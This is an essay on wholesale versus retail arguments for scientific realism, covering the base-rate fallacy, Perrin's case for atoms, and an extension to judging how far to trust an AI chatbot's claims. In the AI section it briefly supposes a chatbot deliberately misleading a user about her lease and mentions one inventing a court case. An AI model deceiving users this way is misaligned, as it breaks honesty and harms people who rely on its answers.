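# Wholesale and Retail Arguments for Realism, and Whether to Trust an AI System Claim by Claim

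## Wholesale and retail arguments, and the question they raise about AI

Philosophers of science distinguish wholesale from retail arguments for believing scientific theories. A wholesale argument is meant to settle whether to believe all or most of a source's claims at once. A retail argument uses evidence specific to a particular claim or kind of thing to argue for or against believing in it. Magnus and Callender (2004) introduced the terms in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, where they argued that neither realists nor anti-realists can win with the best-known wholesale arguments, and that philosophers would do better to argue about particular cases.

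Anyone who relies on an AI system such as a chatbot faces a similar choice. The system will answer questions on medicine, tax law, history and programming, but its user can check only some of the answers. She might reach one verdict on the whole system, or separate verdicts for each domain (a subject area, such as tax law), each claim type (such as a citation, a calculation or a forecast), or each individual claim. The group of claims that a single verdict covers is the unit of assessment, and the philosophers' dispute about science is largely about how big that unit can be before the argument for belief fails.

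### Scientific realism and the two arguments over it

Scientific realism is the view that well-confirmed scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things. "Observable" here means perceivable with the unaided senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* gives planets and platypuses as examples of observable things, and proteins and protons as unobservable ones. Some anti-realists believe what a theory implies about observable things but withhold belief about the rest.

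Realists are usually more cautious than the bare definition suggests. They grant that some of our best theories could be seriously mistaken, and they ask for belief only in theories that belong to a mature field and were not devised just to fit known facts. Many take successful novel predictions as the mark of such a theory. Anti-realists still disagree, and *Small-r realism* (2026), a draft book chapter, traces the disagreement to competing intuitions: realists are impressed by how much science has found out about the world, and anti-realists think this triumphalism overreaches.

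Each intuition has an argument to support it. According to the no-miracles argument, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. Quantum electrodynamics, one of Magnus and Callender's examples, predicts the magnetic moment of the electron to better than one part in a billion. It is hard to believe that a theory could do that while being badly wrong about what electrons are.

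The pessimistic induction is the argument that present theories are probably false because many successful past theories were false. The caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, was successful, but no such fluid exists. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan wrote that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to something real, he could find half a dozen once-successful theories whose terms we now think referred to nothing. If that ratio held generally, a successful theory today would have about a one in seven chance of being true.

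### What makes an argument wholesale

Both arguments are about science in general. Someone who accepts the no-miracles argument has a reason to believe in neutrinos, genes and tectonic plates without looking at the evidence for any of them. Magnus and Callender call this kind of argument wholesale because it concerns all or most of the things that our best theories posit. A retail argument concerns a specific kind of thing, and their example is neutrinos.

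For example, a retail argument that atoms exist cites the evidence scientists themselves used, such as Jean Perrin's 1908 experiments on particles suspended in liquid. A wholesale argument adds that atomic theory belongs to a mature science, and that what mature sciences posit is generally real. Magnus and Callender want to keep the evidence and drop this additional step.

A related distinction is between localism, the view that philosophers should debate realism discipline by discipline, and globalism, the view that they should debate it for all of science together.

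One sort of argument looks retail and isn't. A realist may pick a discipline where the evidence is unusually good, win the case there, and then let the reader assume that the same could be done for the rest of science. The philosopher Arthur Fine complained about this strategy in 1991. Magnus and Callender agree with the complaint and say what is wrong with the inference: to get from a few good cases to most of science, one needs a statistical argument that the cases are representative, and that makes the argument wholesale again. (The same goes for an impressive demonstration of an AI system, if the audience takes it as evidence about everything else that the system will be asked.)

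Magnus and Callender accept that some general questions about success are legitimate, such as why bright silver fishing lures work or whether the eye is generally reliable. But they argue from elementary probability that the general question about the success of science is unproductive.

### The disease test

Suppose everyone who has a disease tests positive for it, as do 5% of people who don't have it. If a patient tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease?

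The question can't be answered yet because it leaves out the base rate, though 95% is a tempting answer. Devitt reports in *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy* that most of the staff and students at Harvard Medical School who were asked a question of this kind gave that answer. In the medical case, the base rate is the share of ill people in the group the patient comes from. For claims, it is the share of true claims in the group a claim is drawn from, before its success or test result is considered.

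If one person in 1,000 has the disease and 1,000 people are tested, the one ill person tests positive. So do about 50 of the 999 healthy people, since 5% of 999 is just under 50. Only one of these 51 positive results is correct, so the patient's chance of being ill is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

In general, where T stands for "true" (or "ill") and S for "successful" (or "tests positive"), the rule is Bayes's theorem:

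P(T given S) = P(S given T) × P(T) ÷ [P(S given T) × P(T) + P(S given not-T) × P(not-T)]

The base rate is P(T), and for a given test, the chance that someone who tests positive is ill depends heavily on it. If one person in 100 is ill, a positive result means a 17% chance of illness. If one in ten is ill, it means a 69% chance. If half are ill, it means a 95% chance, so the tempting answer would have been about right for such a group.

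The test is still useful. Magnus and Callender point out that a health authority could quarantine only the 51 people who tested positive, which would inconvenience 50 healthy people, whereas a quarantine without testing would inconvenience 999. It could also reserve a better and more expensive test for those 51. And in their example infected people eventually develop unmistakable symptoms, so everyone finds out which of the positive results were false.

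### Why the no-miracles argument stalls

In the no-miracles argument, success serves as the positive test. True theories tend to be successful and false ones rarely are, so a successful theory is very probably true. Colin Howson objected in 2000 that this neglects the base rate, and Peter Lewis made the same objection to the pessimistic induction in 2001. Magnus and Callender later combined the two objections to explain why the debate never ends.

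They give the realist generous numbers, assuming that a theory is 90% likely to be successful, that true theories succeed 95% of the time, and that false theories succeed only 5% of the time. The probability that a successful theory is true is then 99.7%. But at those rates, 90% of a group of theories can succeed only if about 94% of them are true in the first place, so the realist has already assumed the conclusion in the first premise.

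Whether the realist can find the base rate by sampling depends on which theories are in the group. Nobody can list, or fairly sample, every theory that anyone considered as a candidate on the way to our present sciences. The theories that mature sciences accept today are easy to sample, but scientists accepted them in large part *because* they were successful. Almost every theory in that group will be successful, whether it is true or false. The false-positive rate, which was supposed to be 5%, is then close to 100%, so learning that a theory is successful barely changes the probability that it is true. Sampling only accepted theories therefore avoids the base-rate problem but introduces what Magnus and Callender call sample selection bias.

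They then pose a dilemma. If there is some way of knowing roughly what share of our current theories are true, we must have independent grounds for thinking particular theories true, and the no-miracles argument is superfluous. If there isn't, the realist has to assume that a good share of current theories are true, which is what the anti-realist denies.

The remedies that work for the medical test do not help here. A sick patient may eventually develop symptoms, but true theories "merely continue to be true", as Magnus and Callender put it. Realists do in effect propose further tests, such as novel predictions or the unification of separate phenomena. Passing them may well raise the probability that a theory is true, but we still need a base rate to work out what that probability is. Magnus and Callender accept the weaker conclusion that success is *some* evidence of truth. In the disease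 example, though, a positive result multiplies the probability of illness by about twenty and still leaves it at 2%, which is far too low for belief.

### Why the pessimistic induction stalls too

Laudan's list has the same problem in reverse. If six in seven of the successful theories of the past were false, that could be because success is a poor sign of truth, or because success is a good sign of truth but nearly all theories in that period were false.

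The second possibility doesn't require unusual assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that one of 121 past theories is true, and that success indicates truth exactly as well as the disease test indicated disease. The true theory succeeds, and so do 5% of the 120 false ones, which is six. Six of the seven successful theories are then false, as in Laudan's ratio, even though nothing is wrong with success as an indicator. A realist can then say that a much larger share of candidate theories are true today than in 1750. If half of today's are true, a successful one has a 95% chance of being true.

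Neither the realist nor the anti-realist has a good way to show whether today's theories, as a group, are better than past ones or the same. Magnus and Callender compare the situation to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and then drawing only from the second. Even if the draws are random, we can't infer anything about the first urn from them unless both urns have the same mixture. Lewis thought that settling the matter would take a survey of past theories of every sort, true and false, successful and unsuccessful. Nobody has tried to carry one out, and it isn't even clear how to count theories, for example how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were.

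This also explains why the two camps fail to answer each other's arguments. Anti-realists collect successful theories that were false, which is evidence about how likely a successful theory is to be true. Realists tighten the definition of success, which changes how likely a false theory is to count as successful. Relating these two probabilities requires the base rate of true theories, which neither side knows.

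Not everyone accepts the diagnosis. Devitt replies that realists only ever claimed truth for well-established theories, so the share of true theories among all theories is irrelevant. Nor do realists neglect the share among well-established theories, since a high share is what they are arguing for. Leah Henderson, whom Devitt cites, made a similar point in 2015 with a medical example. If a doctor sent a patient for testing because she already had symptoms, the rate of illness in the general population is the wrong place to start. Other philosophers have rebuilt the no-miracles argument around how often theories in a field succeed. Devitt's reply may well clear realists of a fallacy, but he thinks they have not adequately supported their claim that truth is highly probable, so the reply does little to help someone decide whether to believe a theory.

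### Two wholesale arguments that do not use statistics

Some wholesale arguments don't involve a population of theories, so they have no base rate to neglect. Magnus and Callender briefly discuss two such arguments and admit that there may be others.

The first is an argument for anti-realism, from the underdetermination of theory by evidence. According to this argument, every theory has rivals that imply exactly the same observations, so no observation could favour one over the others, and we should not believe any of their claims about unobservable things. Magnus and Callender answer that the anti-realist has to decide how strong to make the claim. If it is strong enough to apply everywhere regardless of detail, it also undermines ordinary predictions about observable things, since many hypotheses fit all the observations so far and disagree about tomorrow's. The result is general scepticism,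 which anti-realists don't want. If the claim is weaker, the details of each case matter. Quantum physics, for example, has several rival theories that the evidence may be unable to separate, but they have a good deal in common. A modest realist can believe the common part, though identifying it takes retail work.

The second argument, which is for realism, starts from the fact that scientists routinely combine theories from different fields. When a chemist reports that something is negatively charged, physicists expect it to obey the laws of electrostatics, and the combined prediction makes sense only if "negatively charged" refers to the same real property in both sciences. The realist concludes that we are committed to the unobservable parts of our theories and not just to their observable consequences. Magnus and Callender reply that scientists can't always combine their best theories.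 General relativity treats the geometry of spacetime as changing with the matter in it, while quantum theory treats it as fixed, so the two theories contradict each other. Someone has to check whether each combination is a good one, and the argument may then support realism about some things and not others.

I find it natural

 to give these two replies less weight than the base-rate argument, since Magnus and Callender themselves call them "necessarily brief".

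### When a statistical argument is acceptable

Retail arguments can be statistical too. When physicists announced the W particle, which carries the weak nuclear force, they had detected events that matched the predicted mass and momentum. Other processes can mimic such events, and if mimics were common, the match would have been weak evidence. The argument therefore needed a base rate, meaning how often mimics should occur, and physicists could calculate it from independently tested theories of the other particles and collisions involved.

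Magnus and Callender think a profitable debate about realism must either avoid sweeping statistical arguments or use ones whose base rates people can determine independently. Because base rates can be more or less knowable, they conclude that wholesale and retail arguments lie on a continuum.

### The wholesale argument about an AI system

Magnus and Callender wrote about theories, not informants, and nobody seems to have applied their distinction to AI by name. Magnus's own *On trusting chatbots* argues that no single rate of truth fits a chatbot, but it doesn't use the distinction. The application below therefore extends Magnus and Callender's argument, and they may not agree with it.

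Here, a claim is checkable if the user can establish whether it is true with acceptable effort and expense and without relying on the AI, and uncheckable otherwise. One can argue, by analogy with the no-miracles argument, that because the system is right where we check it, it is also right elsewhere. On this view, it would be a strange coincidence if the system's competence ended exactly where our ability to check does.

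Wholesale arguments can also be negative. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a court case may make a small pessimistic induction and decide to believe nothing more from it or its successors. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard objects to trusting the whole technology on different grounds. He argues that generative AI is an unsafe source of information (roughly, one that could too easily have led its user to a false belief) and that trusting it is therefore not a way to gain knowledge.

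Two recent works apply related ideas from the realism debate to AI, though neither is about whether to believe a system's next claim. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) offers a no-miracles argument that predictive success, such as that of the weather model GraphCast, supports the existence inside the system of hidden "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about anything. One could accept this and still have no idea how far to believe a chatbot on tax law. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues from underdetermination that a model's accurate predictions and coherent explanations are not enough to show that it has found the real mechanism, because in many of the settings where machine learning does best, incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same data. McCormick thinks language models make this worse because they tend to reduce the many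 possible explanations to one fluent story. This is a position paper and does not measure the problem, but its scope is well chosen because it covers only mechanistic explanations from observational data and not other types of claim, such as the system's arithmetic.

The main disanalogy between theories and AI systems is that an AI system's rate of true claims can be measured wherever its claims are checkable. Nobody can look up what share of current physical theories are true, but a pharmacist can look up 200 of a chatbot's statements about drug doses and count how many are correct. Looking them up plays the part of the rash in the medical example. The result is a track record, meaning the proportion of a source's checked claims, within a stated unit of assessment, that were correct. If she checked a fair sample, the track record is also an independent estimate of the base rate for that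 group of claims, which is the kind of estimate Magnus and Callender accept.

Their dilemma is weaker here. With theories, one could know the base rate only by already having grounds for believing them, which made the no-miracles argument superfluous. The pharmacist also has grounds for believing the 200 statements she looked up, but the base rate she gets from them helps her judge the next statement, which she hasn't looked up.

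It matters which group the base rate comes from, though. In an invented example, a system is right in 90% of its claims about common drugs and 30% of its citations of obscure papers. The user runs a quick test by asking again in a fresh session and checking whether the answer stays the same. True answers always pass, and false ones pass half the time. A drug claim that passes is then about 95% likely to be true, and a citation that passes about 46%. If the user had pooled equal numbers of both into one base rate of 60%, she would have given every claim that passed a 75% chance of being true, which is too low for the drug claims and much too high for the citations.

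The urn problem returns when claims can't be checked. The pharmacist draws only from the urn of checkable claims, and more draws from it won't show whether the uncheckable urn has the same mixture. Selection bias has a counterpart here too. If a developer chooses which version of a model to release partly by its score on some set of questions, a high score on those questions is partly a result of that choice.

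Testing on known answers means judging a source on questions one can already answer before trusting it on others. Magnus calls this "calibration", but in work on AI that word usually has a statistical sense, and from here on it has only that sense. A system is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence turn out to be true, and likewise for other levels of confidence. A calibrated system can still do badly on a test with known answers. For example, a system that is right only half the time is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of its claims 50% confidence.

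### Two things that "retail" can mean

Someone who gives up on a single verdict about the whole system might decide to trust it retail, claim by claim. This could mean either of two things, which are easy to confuse.

Judging an AI system claim by claim could mean relying on its track record within a domain. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that her landlord owes her 60 days' notice. She has checked 40 of its earlier answers on housing law, and 38 were right, so she believes this one. Judging claim by claim could also mean looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot. In that case, she would find the local ordinance and read what it requires.

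The track record supports every answer in the domain equally, including the wrong ones. Two of the 40 were wrong, and she could not have identified them from the figure of 38 out of 40. The ordinance bears only on this answer. Different discoveries would also undermine the two kinds of support. Learning that the developer replaced the model last night would weaken the support from the track record but not from the ordinance. Learning that the council repealed the ordinance last year would do the reverse.

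Magnus and Callender's own examples of retail arguments mostly rely on evidence about the specific claim. Perrin's experiments, for instance, were evidence about atoms regardless of physicists' general record. An AI system's track record in housing law is closer to a small-scale wholesale argument, because it is still a statistical argument about a population of claims, though the population is smaller and someone can measure the base rate. That puts it well towards the respectable end of their continuum, but it differs from evidence about a particular landlord's obligations. Advice to trust AI "case by case" is ambiguous because it could refer to either the track record or the evidence about the specific claim.

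Evidence that bypasses the source is better when it is available, but getting it takes time, effort or money. Once the tenant has read and understood the ordinance, she no longer needs the chatbot's word for what it requires, although the chatbot may have saved her time by telling her what to look for. An uncheckable claim is, by definition, one she can't settle this way with the resources she is willing to spend. She may still find evidence that makes the claim more or less likely, but for the rest she has to rely on what she knows about the source.

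What the tenant knows about the chatbot may not divide neatly by domain, either. A false theory of heat does not, on its own, make a theory of continental drift more likely to be false. But one AI system produces the answers on both housing law and medicine, so a feature such as its honesty, or a flaw in its training, could be a shared cause that affects both. If she found out that the chatbot had deliberately misled her about her lease, she would be foolish to go on trusting it about her medication just because its record on medication was clean.

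## Arguing case by case in science, and whether it can stand alone

Magnus and Callender say much more about why wholesale arguments fail than about how a retail argument succeeds. Philosophers who want an example of success usually turn to Jean Perrin's work on atoms. Chen and Hricko (2023), in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, cite a dozen philosophers who have written about it. Nearly all the objections to retail arguments have also come up in discussions of Perrin, so his case is useful for examining both what such an argument contains and what it assumes.

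### Perrin's case for atoms

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw that pollen suspended in water moves constantly and irregularly, as dust does in air. For most of the century nobody could explain this motion, though physicists had the kinetic theory, on which a gas consists of unobservable particles in random motion. In 1905 Albert Einstein suggested that the molecules of a liquid push the grains about, and he worked out how the visible motion should depend on the number of molecules. That number is usually given as Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a sample whose weight in grams equals the substance's molecular weight (18 grams for water).

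One of Einstein's equations is:

mean square displacement = (R × T × t) ÷ (3π × η × a × N)

To get the left-hand side, an experimenter measures how far each grain moves along one direction in a time t, squares the distances and averages them. On the right, R is the constant from the ideal gas law, T is the absolute temperature, η is the viscosity of the liquid and a is the radius of a grain. She can measure everything except N, so the equation gives her N. If N is about 6 × 10²³, a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at room temperature, should typically wander about seven thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. If N were a hundred times larger, it would wander a tenth as far. If matter were continuous, N would in effect be infinite and the grain would not move at all from this cause.

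An equation that gives N from the motion of grains doesn't show that molecules cause the motion. Vibration from the street or currents in an unevenly warming liquid might cause it. Peter Achinstein's 2002 account of the case therefore begins by eliminating other causes. According to Fitzpatrick's *Doing Away with the No Miracles Argument* (2013), Achinstein's account is that experiments by Perrin, Louis Georges Gouy and others ruled out every admissible cause of Brownian motion except forces inside the liquid.

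Achinstein then turns to the convergence of estimates of N. Perrin's work yielded several that agreed, and experiments on phenomena quite different from Brownian motion gave similar values, all close to 6 × 10²³. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* counts thirteen independent procedures and gives the usual rationale that, if there were no molecules, it would be a wildly improbable coincidence for all of them to agree on the number of molecules in a unit of substance.

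Invented numbers can show roughly how strong this argument can be. Suppose that, if there were no molecules, each procedure's result would be equally likely to fall in any of ten orders of magnitude. The chance that the other twelve results would all fall in the same order of magnitude as the first is one in a trillion. If molecules exist and the procedures work, agreement is close to certain. Someone who initially thought there was a one in a million chance that molecules exist would end up with odds of about a million to one that they do. The disease test discussed earlier multiplied the odds by only twenty, which is why a low base rate could outweigh a positive result.

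So a retail argument can use a base rate and still work when we don't know that rate exactly. Magnus and Callender make a similar point about Jon Dorling's work on disputes over particular entities. They say there may well be starting probabilities that realists and anti-realists could have agreed on before the evidence came in, but they can't imagine how anyone would find such probabilities for science as a whole.

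The multiplication is valid only if the procedures are independent. If six of the thirteen had relied on the same mistaken assumption, their errors would have been correlated and their agreement would have been much weaker evidence.

### What the argument takes for granted

Perrin's argument depends on background beliefs as well as measurements, and Fitzpatrick lists some of them. Perrin believed that the experiments had eliminated the other conceivable causes, and that such similar values of N would be unlikely if the atomic theory were false. He also believed that visible grains behave like invisible molecules. He needed this last belief because one of his methods was to count the grains at different heights in a liquid. The grains thin out with height, as air does, and the rate of thinning gives N only if they obey the same law as the molecules of a gas.

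An anti-realist can challenge any of these beliefs. The step from visible grains to invisible molecules looks the most vulnerable, since the anti-realist's position is that we shouldn't extend what we know about observable things to unobservable ones. Achinstein replies that everyone accepts inferences from bodies we have observed to bodies we could observe but haven't. Whether a body is observable depends largely on its size, and when we vary size, we find that it makes no difference to whether a body has mass, for example. Without some other reason to think that unobservable bodies are special, it is ad hoc to accept these inferences but reject inferences to unobservable bodies.

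That reply is a philosophical one that isn't in Perrin's papers, and it applies to many things besides atoms. Fitzpatrick concludes that Achinstein was wrong to describe the argument for realism about atoms as purely experimental. Modern anti-realists accept the evidence that scientists collect but disagree with realists about how much belief it justifies, and repeating the evidence won't settle that. What Fitzpatrick calls the local strategy is therefore partly philosophical. A realist takes a specific claim, such as that continents move on tectonic plates, looks at the evidence that persuaded scientists of it, and answers anti-realist challenges as they arise. Fitzpatrick thinks anti-realism is easier to maintain in the abstract than when considering a case like Perrin's.

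Philosophers disagree about how much Perrin's evidence establishes. Bas van Fraassen is the best-known defender of the view that one can accept a theory while staying agnostic about the unobservable things in it. In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, van Fraassen (2008) argues that realists' accounts distort both Perrin's work and its significance. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration* objects that those who praise the convergence rarely examine what part it played in Perrin's work or in persuading other scientists.

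Chen and Hricko think Perrin established less than the atomic theory. In their view, he gave us good reason to believe in atoms and molecules in a minimal sense, as discrete particles too small to observe. They argue that he didn't confirm the kinetic theory of gases or Einstein's theory of Brownian motion, because he used both to work out N, and a result can't confirm the theories used to calculate it. (One might reply that if those theories were badly wrong, the different procedures should have given different answers, so their agreement is some evidence for the theories.) Chen and Hricko's narrower reading illustrates an advantage of arguing retail. Defenders of the no-miracles argument conclude that we should believe a successful theory and must then work out which parts they meant, whereas someone who starts from Perrin's experiments can ask directly which claims the experiments bear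 on.

### When the evidence needs a background rate

No one argued for atoms on the grounds that most atomic theories turn out to be true. Magnus and Callender think this is why the debate could end. Max Planck, whom they call atomism's most forceful opponent, changed his mind because of argument and experiment.

In particle physics, by contrast, arguments for new particles are often statistical. Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam's theory, which treats electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force together, required the W particle. The events that physicists presented as evidence for it matched the predictions and lacked the jets of particles that would have suggested something else. Even so, the argument depended on how often other processes would produce similar events, which physicists had to calculate from other theories.

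A critic can object that the theories supplying the background rate also rest on evidence, which may need background rates of its own, and so on until the justification for all of physics is circular. Magnus and Callender see no particular reason to think it works this way. If it does, and the circle is wide enough, they think the objection becomes general scepticism rather than a doubt about the W particle, and nobody in the realism debate is trying to defend general scepticism. Their reply is brief, but it seems right to place the burden on the critic. Physicists estimate backgrounds with different instruments and separate experimental checks, and a critic who suspects circularity in a particular estimate can look for it there.

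### Why a history of failure is harder to turn against one case

Fitzpatrick doesn't think the no-miracles argument commits the base-rate fallacy. He recommends the local strategy anyway, mainly because of how it handles the pessimistic induction. So the case for arguing retail doesn't depend on Magnus and Callender's diagnosis.

Someone who defends realism with the no-miracles argument claims a general link between success and truth, even if she only wants to justify believing in molecules. Every successful but false theory in history therefore counts against her. To keep the link, Fitzpatrick says, she has to defend two sweeping historical claims. One is that most of the truly successful theories that scientists have since replaced were approximately true in some substantial respect. The other is that whatever in those theories produced their success survives in today's theories.

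Someone who believes in molecules because of Perrin's evidence has made no claim about success in general. A pessimist can still point out that earlier scientists also thought they had strong evidence for phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release) or the ether (a medium supposed to carry light). Fitzpatrick replies, drawing on Sherrilyn Roush's 2010 work on the pessimistic induction, that the evidence for phlogiston was different from Perrin's and supported a different conclusion. The realist can even grant that it was good evidence at the time. The pessimist must then explain why the failure of a conclusion drawn from one body of evidence should lower our confidence in a conclusion drawn from another.

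The obvious explanation is that the methods were the same. If scientists reasoned from evidence to phlogiston in the same way that Perrin reasoned from evidence to molecules, and they were wrong, he may have been wrong too. Roush replies that experimental and statistical techniques are very different from those of a century ago, and that scientists made many of the changes because they recognised earlier mistakes.

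Fitzpatrick isn't satisfied with this. A reviewer pointed out that if methods have changed so much, they will probably change again, which might undermine confidence in the present ones. This worry is weaker than it sounds, because a method that can be improved may still be reliable. Fitzpatrick is more concerned that one method, inference to the best explanation, seems to have been used all along. It means believing a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. At some level of description, both Perrin and the ether theorists used it.

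His own answer is that this level of description leaves out what made Perrin's inference good. The inference was strong because of the background beliefs set out above about grains, liquids and the causes of motion. Someone could dispute those beliefs, but the failure of an inference about the ether isn't evidence against any of them.

This answer helps, but the ether theorists were also confident in their background beliefs, and their situation may have felt to them much as Perrin's did to him. Kyle Stanford developed a version of this worry in 2006, arguing that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that later scientists judged to be better supported by the same evidence, and that today's scientists presumably have the same limitation. This threatens reasoning by elimination in particular, because ruling out the other causes on a list doesn't establish the one that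 remains if the true cause was never on the list. Fitzpatrick says in a note that localists must consider Stanford's argument, but he doesn't claim to have answered it.

Perrin's case has some protection that elimination alone wouldn't give it. An alternative that nobody has thought of would have to explain both the jiggling of grains and why such different procedures give the same number. Such an alternative could exist, but it would probably have to include something that comes in countable units, and so agree with the minimal claim that Chen and Hricko think Perrin established. Many other scientific arguments consist of elimination and little else, and Stanford's worry applies fully to them.

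### What a general doctrine can still say

In *Small-r realism*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that judging science case by case still leaves room for a general form of scientific realism. He divides the realist's intuition into two parts: that we have the means to discover deep truths about the world, and that our present sciences have used those means successfully. He argues that only the first can be a general doctrine. The second depends on the state of a particular science at a particular time, and only a study of that science can establish it.

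Norton's general doctrine is that experience can give scientific claims very strong inductive support, which makes them likely but never certain, and that nothing else can make them certain either. The doctrine doesn't imply that any current theory is true. He thinks a survey of individual sciences would be encouraging, though not uniformly. For instance, the evidence that the universe has been expanding from a big bang is strong, but no theory of quantum gravity has support comparable to that of ordinary chemistry.

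The case-by-case approach also applies to what it means to believe a theory. Physicists have excellent evidence for a theory that treats liquids and gases as continuous, but they know it isn't literally true, because both consist of molecules. Entropy is a harder case. When a kilogram of water boils at 100°C, its entropy rises by 6.0471 kilojoules per kelvin. That measurement has been secure since the nineteenth century, but physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether entropy is a physical quantity like energy, a measure of information or something else. If we took all mature science literally, we would wrongly conclude that fluids are continuous, and we still wouldn't know what entropy is.

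Norton doesn't think fallibility should worry us much, and he illustrates this with life expectancy. The average 20-year-old American can expect to live another 55.63 years, or 20,319 days. If she infers each morning that today will not be her last day, she will on average be right 20,318 times and wrong once. In the same way, if we accept very many strongly supported scientific claims, we should expect an occasional failure and keep accepting claims with that kind of support.

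A pessimist would say that this assumes what is in dispute. We know how rarely the 20-year-old's inference fails because actuaries have counted deaths. Nobody has a comparable count for scientific theories, and the pessimist argues that apparently strong support has failed far more often than the example suggests. Norton responds that the pessimistic induction discounts the evidence for every present science without examining any of it. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish how often such evidence misleads, and neither does small-r realism, which shows us where to look for reasons to believe a theory.

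### Whether Perrin needed a wholesale argument first

Stathis Psillos, a leading defender of the no-miracles argument, admires Perrin's case. According to Fitzpatrick, Psillos thinks the direct evidence for molecules is strong enough to outweigh any doubts the history of science raises about unobservable things. But he thinks arguments like Perrin's are incomplete, because they depend on something more general that they can't establish.

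In his view, they depend on a realist framework. Perrin assumed that we can legitimately explain what we see by supposing that unseen things exist, and that observations can confirm such suppositions. The physicist Pierre Duhem assumed neither. He regarded unobservable entities as dubious metaphysics, so a fourteenth estimate of N would probably not have changed his mind. He never accepted atoms, even after Perrin had persuaded many other opponents.

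Fitzpatrick concedes this but replies that the no-miracles argument is no better off, as Psillos now accepts. Duhem could agree that the atomic theory is successful and still refuse to explain its success by supposing that atoms exist. A realist who wants to persuade someone like Duhem needs a separate argument for the framework, and Psillos has proposed one that doesn't rely on the no-miracles argument. Accepting the framework also leaves almost everything open, since one could agree that explanations that appeal to unobservable things are legitimate in principle and still think that no current theory has enough evidence behind it.

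Chen and Hricko concede less. They deny that Perrin needed a general commitment to explaining things by positing unobservable ones. They think he needed only the more specific principle that if an experiment can determine how many particles are in a given amount of a substance, we have good reason to believe in the particles. Someone as strict as Duhem would presumably reject this principle too, or say that the experiment determined a useful constant without counting anything. So their reply still relies on an assumption, though a narrower one.

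Psillos also wants a general defence of inference to the best explanation, and he now uses the no-miracles argument mainly for this purpose. Scientific methods rely on background theories, and these methods work. Psillos thinks the best explanation of their success is that the background theories are approximately true. Since scientists mostly arrived at those theories by inference to the best explanation, he concludes that such inference tends to produce approximately true theories. The argument is itself an inference to the best explanation, which makes it circular in a sense. Psillos thinks the circle isn't vicious, because the reliability of the rule isn't one of the premises.

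Fitzpatrick replies by citing Psillos himself, who wrote in 2007 that the structure and strength of an inference to the best explanation depend on the context, because background knowledge determines which rival explanations are worth considering and how they rank. For example, the double helix was the best explanation of the evidence about DNA given what biologists already knew. If these inferences depend on context in this way, Fitzpatrick says, it makes little sense to ask how reliable they are in general. That would be a bit like asking how reliable measurement is without saying what is being measured or with what instrument.

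### Whether a retail argument stays retail

But Fitzpatrick's reply invites another objection. We usually show that a disputed inference is good by pointing out that it resembles other inferences that have turned out well. A strict localist, who holds that every good inference is good for its own local reasons, seems to have given up that option.

Leah Henderson turned this into a dilemma in 2018. If localists give no general account of the reasoning in a case, they may be unable to say what makes it legitimate. If they do give one, localism may become a kind of globalism. She concludes that localists can answer some anti-realist challenges, but can answer others only by weakening their own positive arguments. Their reply to the pessimistic induction has this effect, because the more they insist that Perrin's reasoning was unlike the reasoning that failed in other cases, the less they can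 support it by its likeness to reasoning that succeeded.

Paul Dicken raised a related problem in 2013. As Chen and Hricko summarise it, he argued that localists who only look at what scientists do never assess it, although assessing it is presumably one of the main purposes of the realism debate. If they do assess it, they seem to need global arguments. For example, a philosopher who reports that Perrin convinced most physicists has told us some history, but not whether those physicists should have been convinced.

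Chen and Hricko answer both dilemmas with what they call criteria of reality, conditions that justify belief in a thing when an experiment satisfies them. The most famous is Ian Hacking's, about using particles in experiments: "If you can spray them, then they are real." Critics have found apparent counterexamples to Hacking's criterion and to Psillos's rule that we may believe the parts of a theory that were indispensable to a successful new prediction. Chen and Hricko therefore allow different criteria for different cases. The criteria are general enough to let us assess what a scientist did, but we have to judge case by case whether a criterion applies and whether the experiment satisfied it.

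One could cheat to save any criterion by declaring it inappropriate wherever it fails, so Chen and Hricko require an independent reason for setting a counterexample aside. Even so, a criterion that applies to several cases has a record, and that record could turn out to be bad. A localist who relies on such a criterion is therefore open to a small pessimistic induction, and Henderson is right that localists can't have the benefits of generality without some of its risks. But this is a much smaller burden than defending most of the history of science, and people could actually examine the record of one experimental criterion.

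Magnus and Callender consider a more ambitious version of the objection, which they credit to an anonymous referee. By the early twentieth century, it was reasonable to believe in atoms. Let F stand for whatever features of the situation made it reasonable. Then, as a general rule, one should believe in the main things a science posits whenever F is present. So every good retail argument would seem to contain a wholesale argument.

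They reply that this raises an old puzzle, the problem of the criterion. To know which of our beliefs are justified, we seem to need a rule for telling them from the rest. But to know whether a rule is any good, we seem to need to know already which beliefs are justified. Descartes started from a rule, that we may believe whatever we perceive clearly and distinctly. G. E. Moore started from particular beliefs that he was sure he was entitled to. Retail arguments use Moore's approach. We judge that Perrin's evidence was good enough, and look for a rule afterwards if we want one.

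Magnus and Callender admit that a rule covering all good retail arguments may exist, but they doubt it would be useful. The historical episodes are so complicated that F might turn out to be a long list of alternatives, such as "thirteen agreeing measurements, or a known background rate with a clear excess of events, or …". Nobody could apply such a rule to a new case without first working through the retail argument for that case. This seems a good answer to the charge that retail arguments are secretly wholesale, but it doesn't answer Duhem, who didn't share the judgement about atoms that the method starts from. Magnus and Callender don't claim to have settled the larger puzzle.

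Because Perrin's work is such a popular example, we should also watch for what Magnus and Callender call an ersatz retail argument, in which realists let one good case stand in for the rest of science. Arthur Fine complained about this practice. As Fitzpatrick reads him, Achinstein seems to suggest that realists could find similar experimental arguments for other key parts of modern science. That is reasonable as a plan for further work, but as a reason to believe the other parts now, it is open to Fine's complaint. Philosophers picked Perrin's case because it is exceptionally strong, so we can infer little from it about typical cases.

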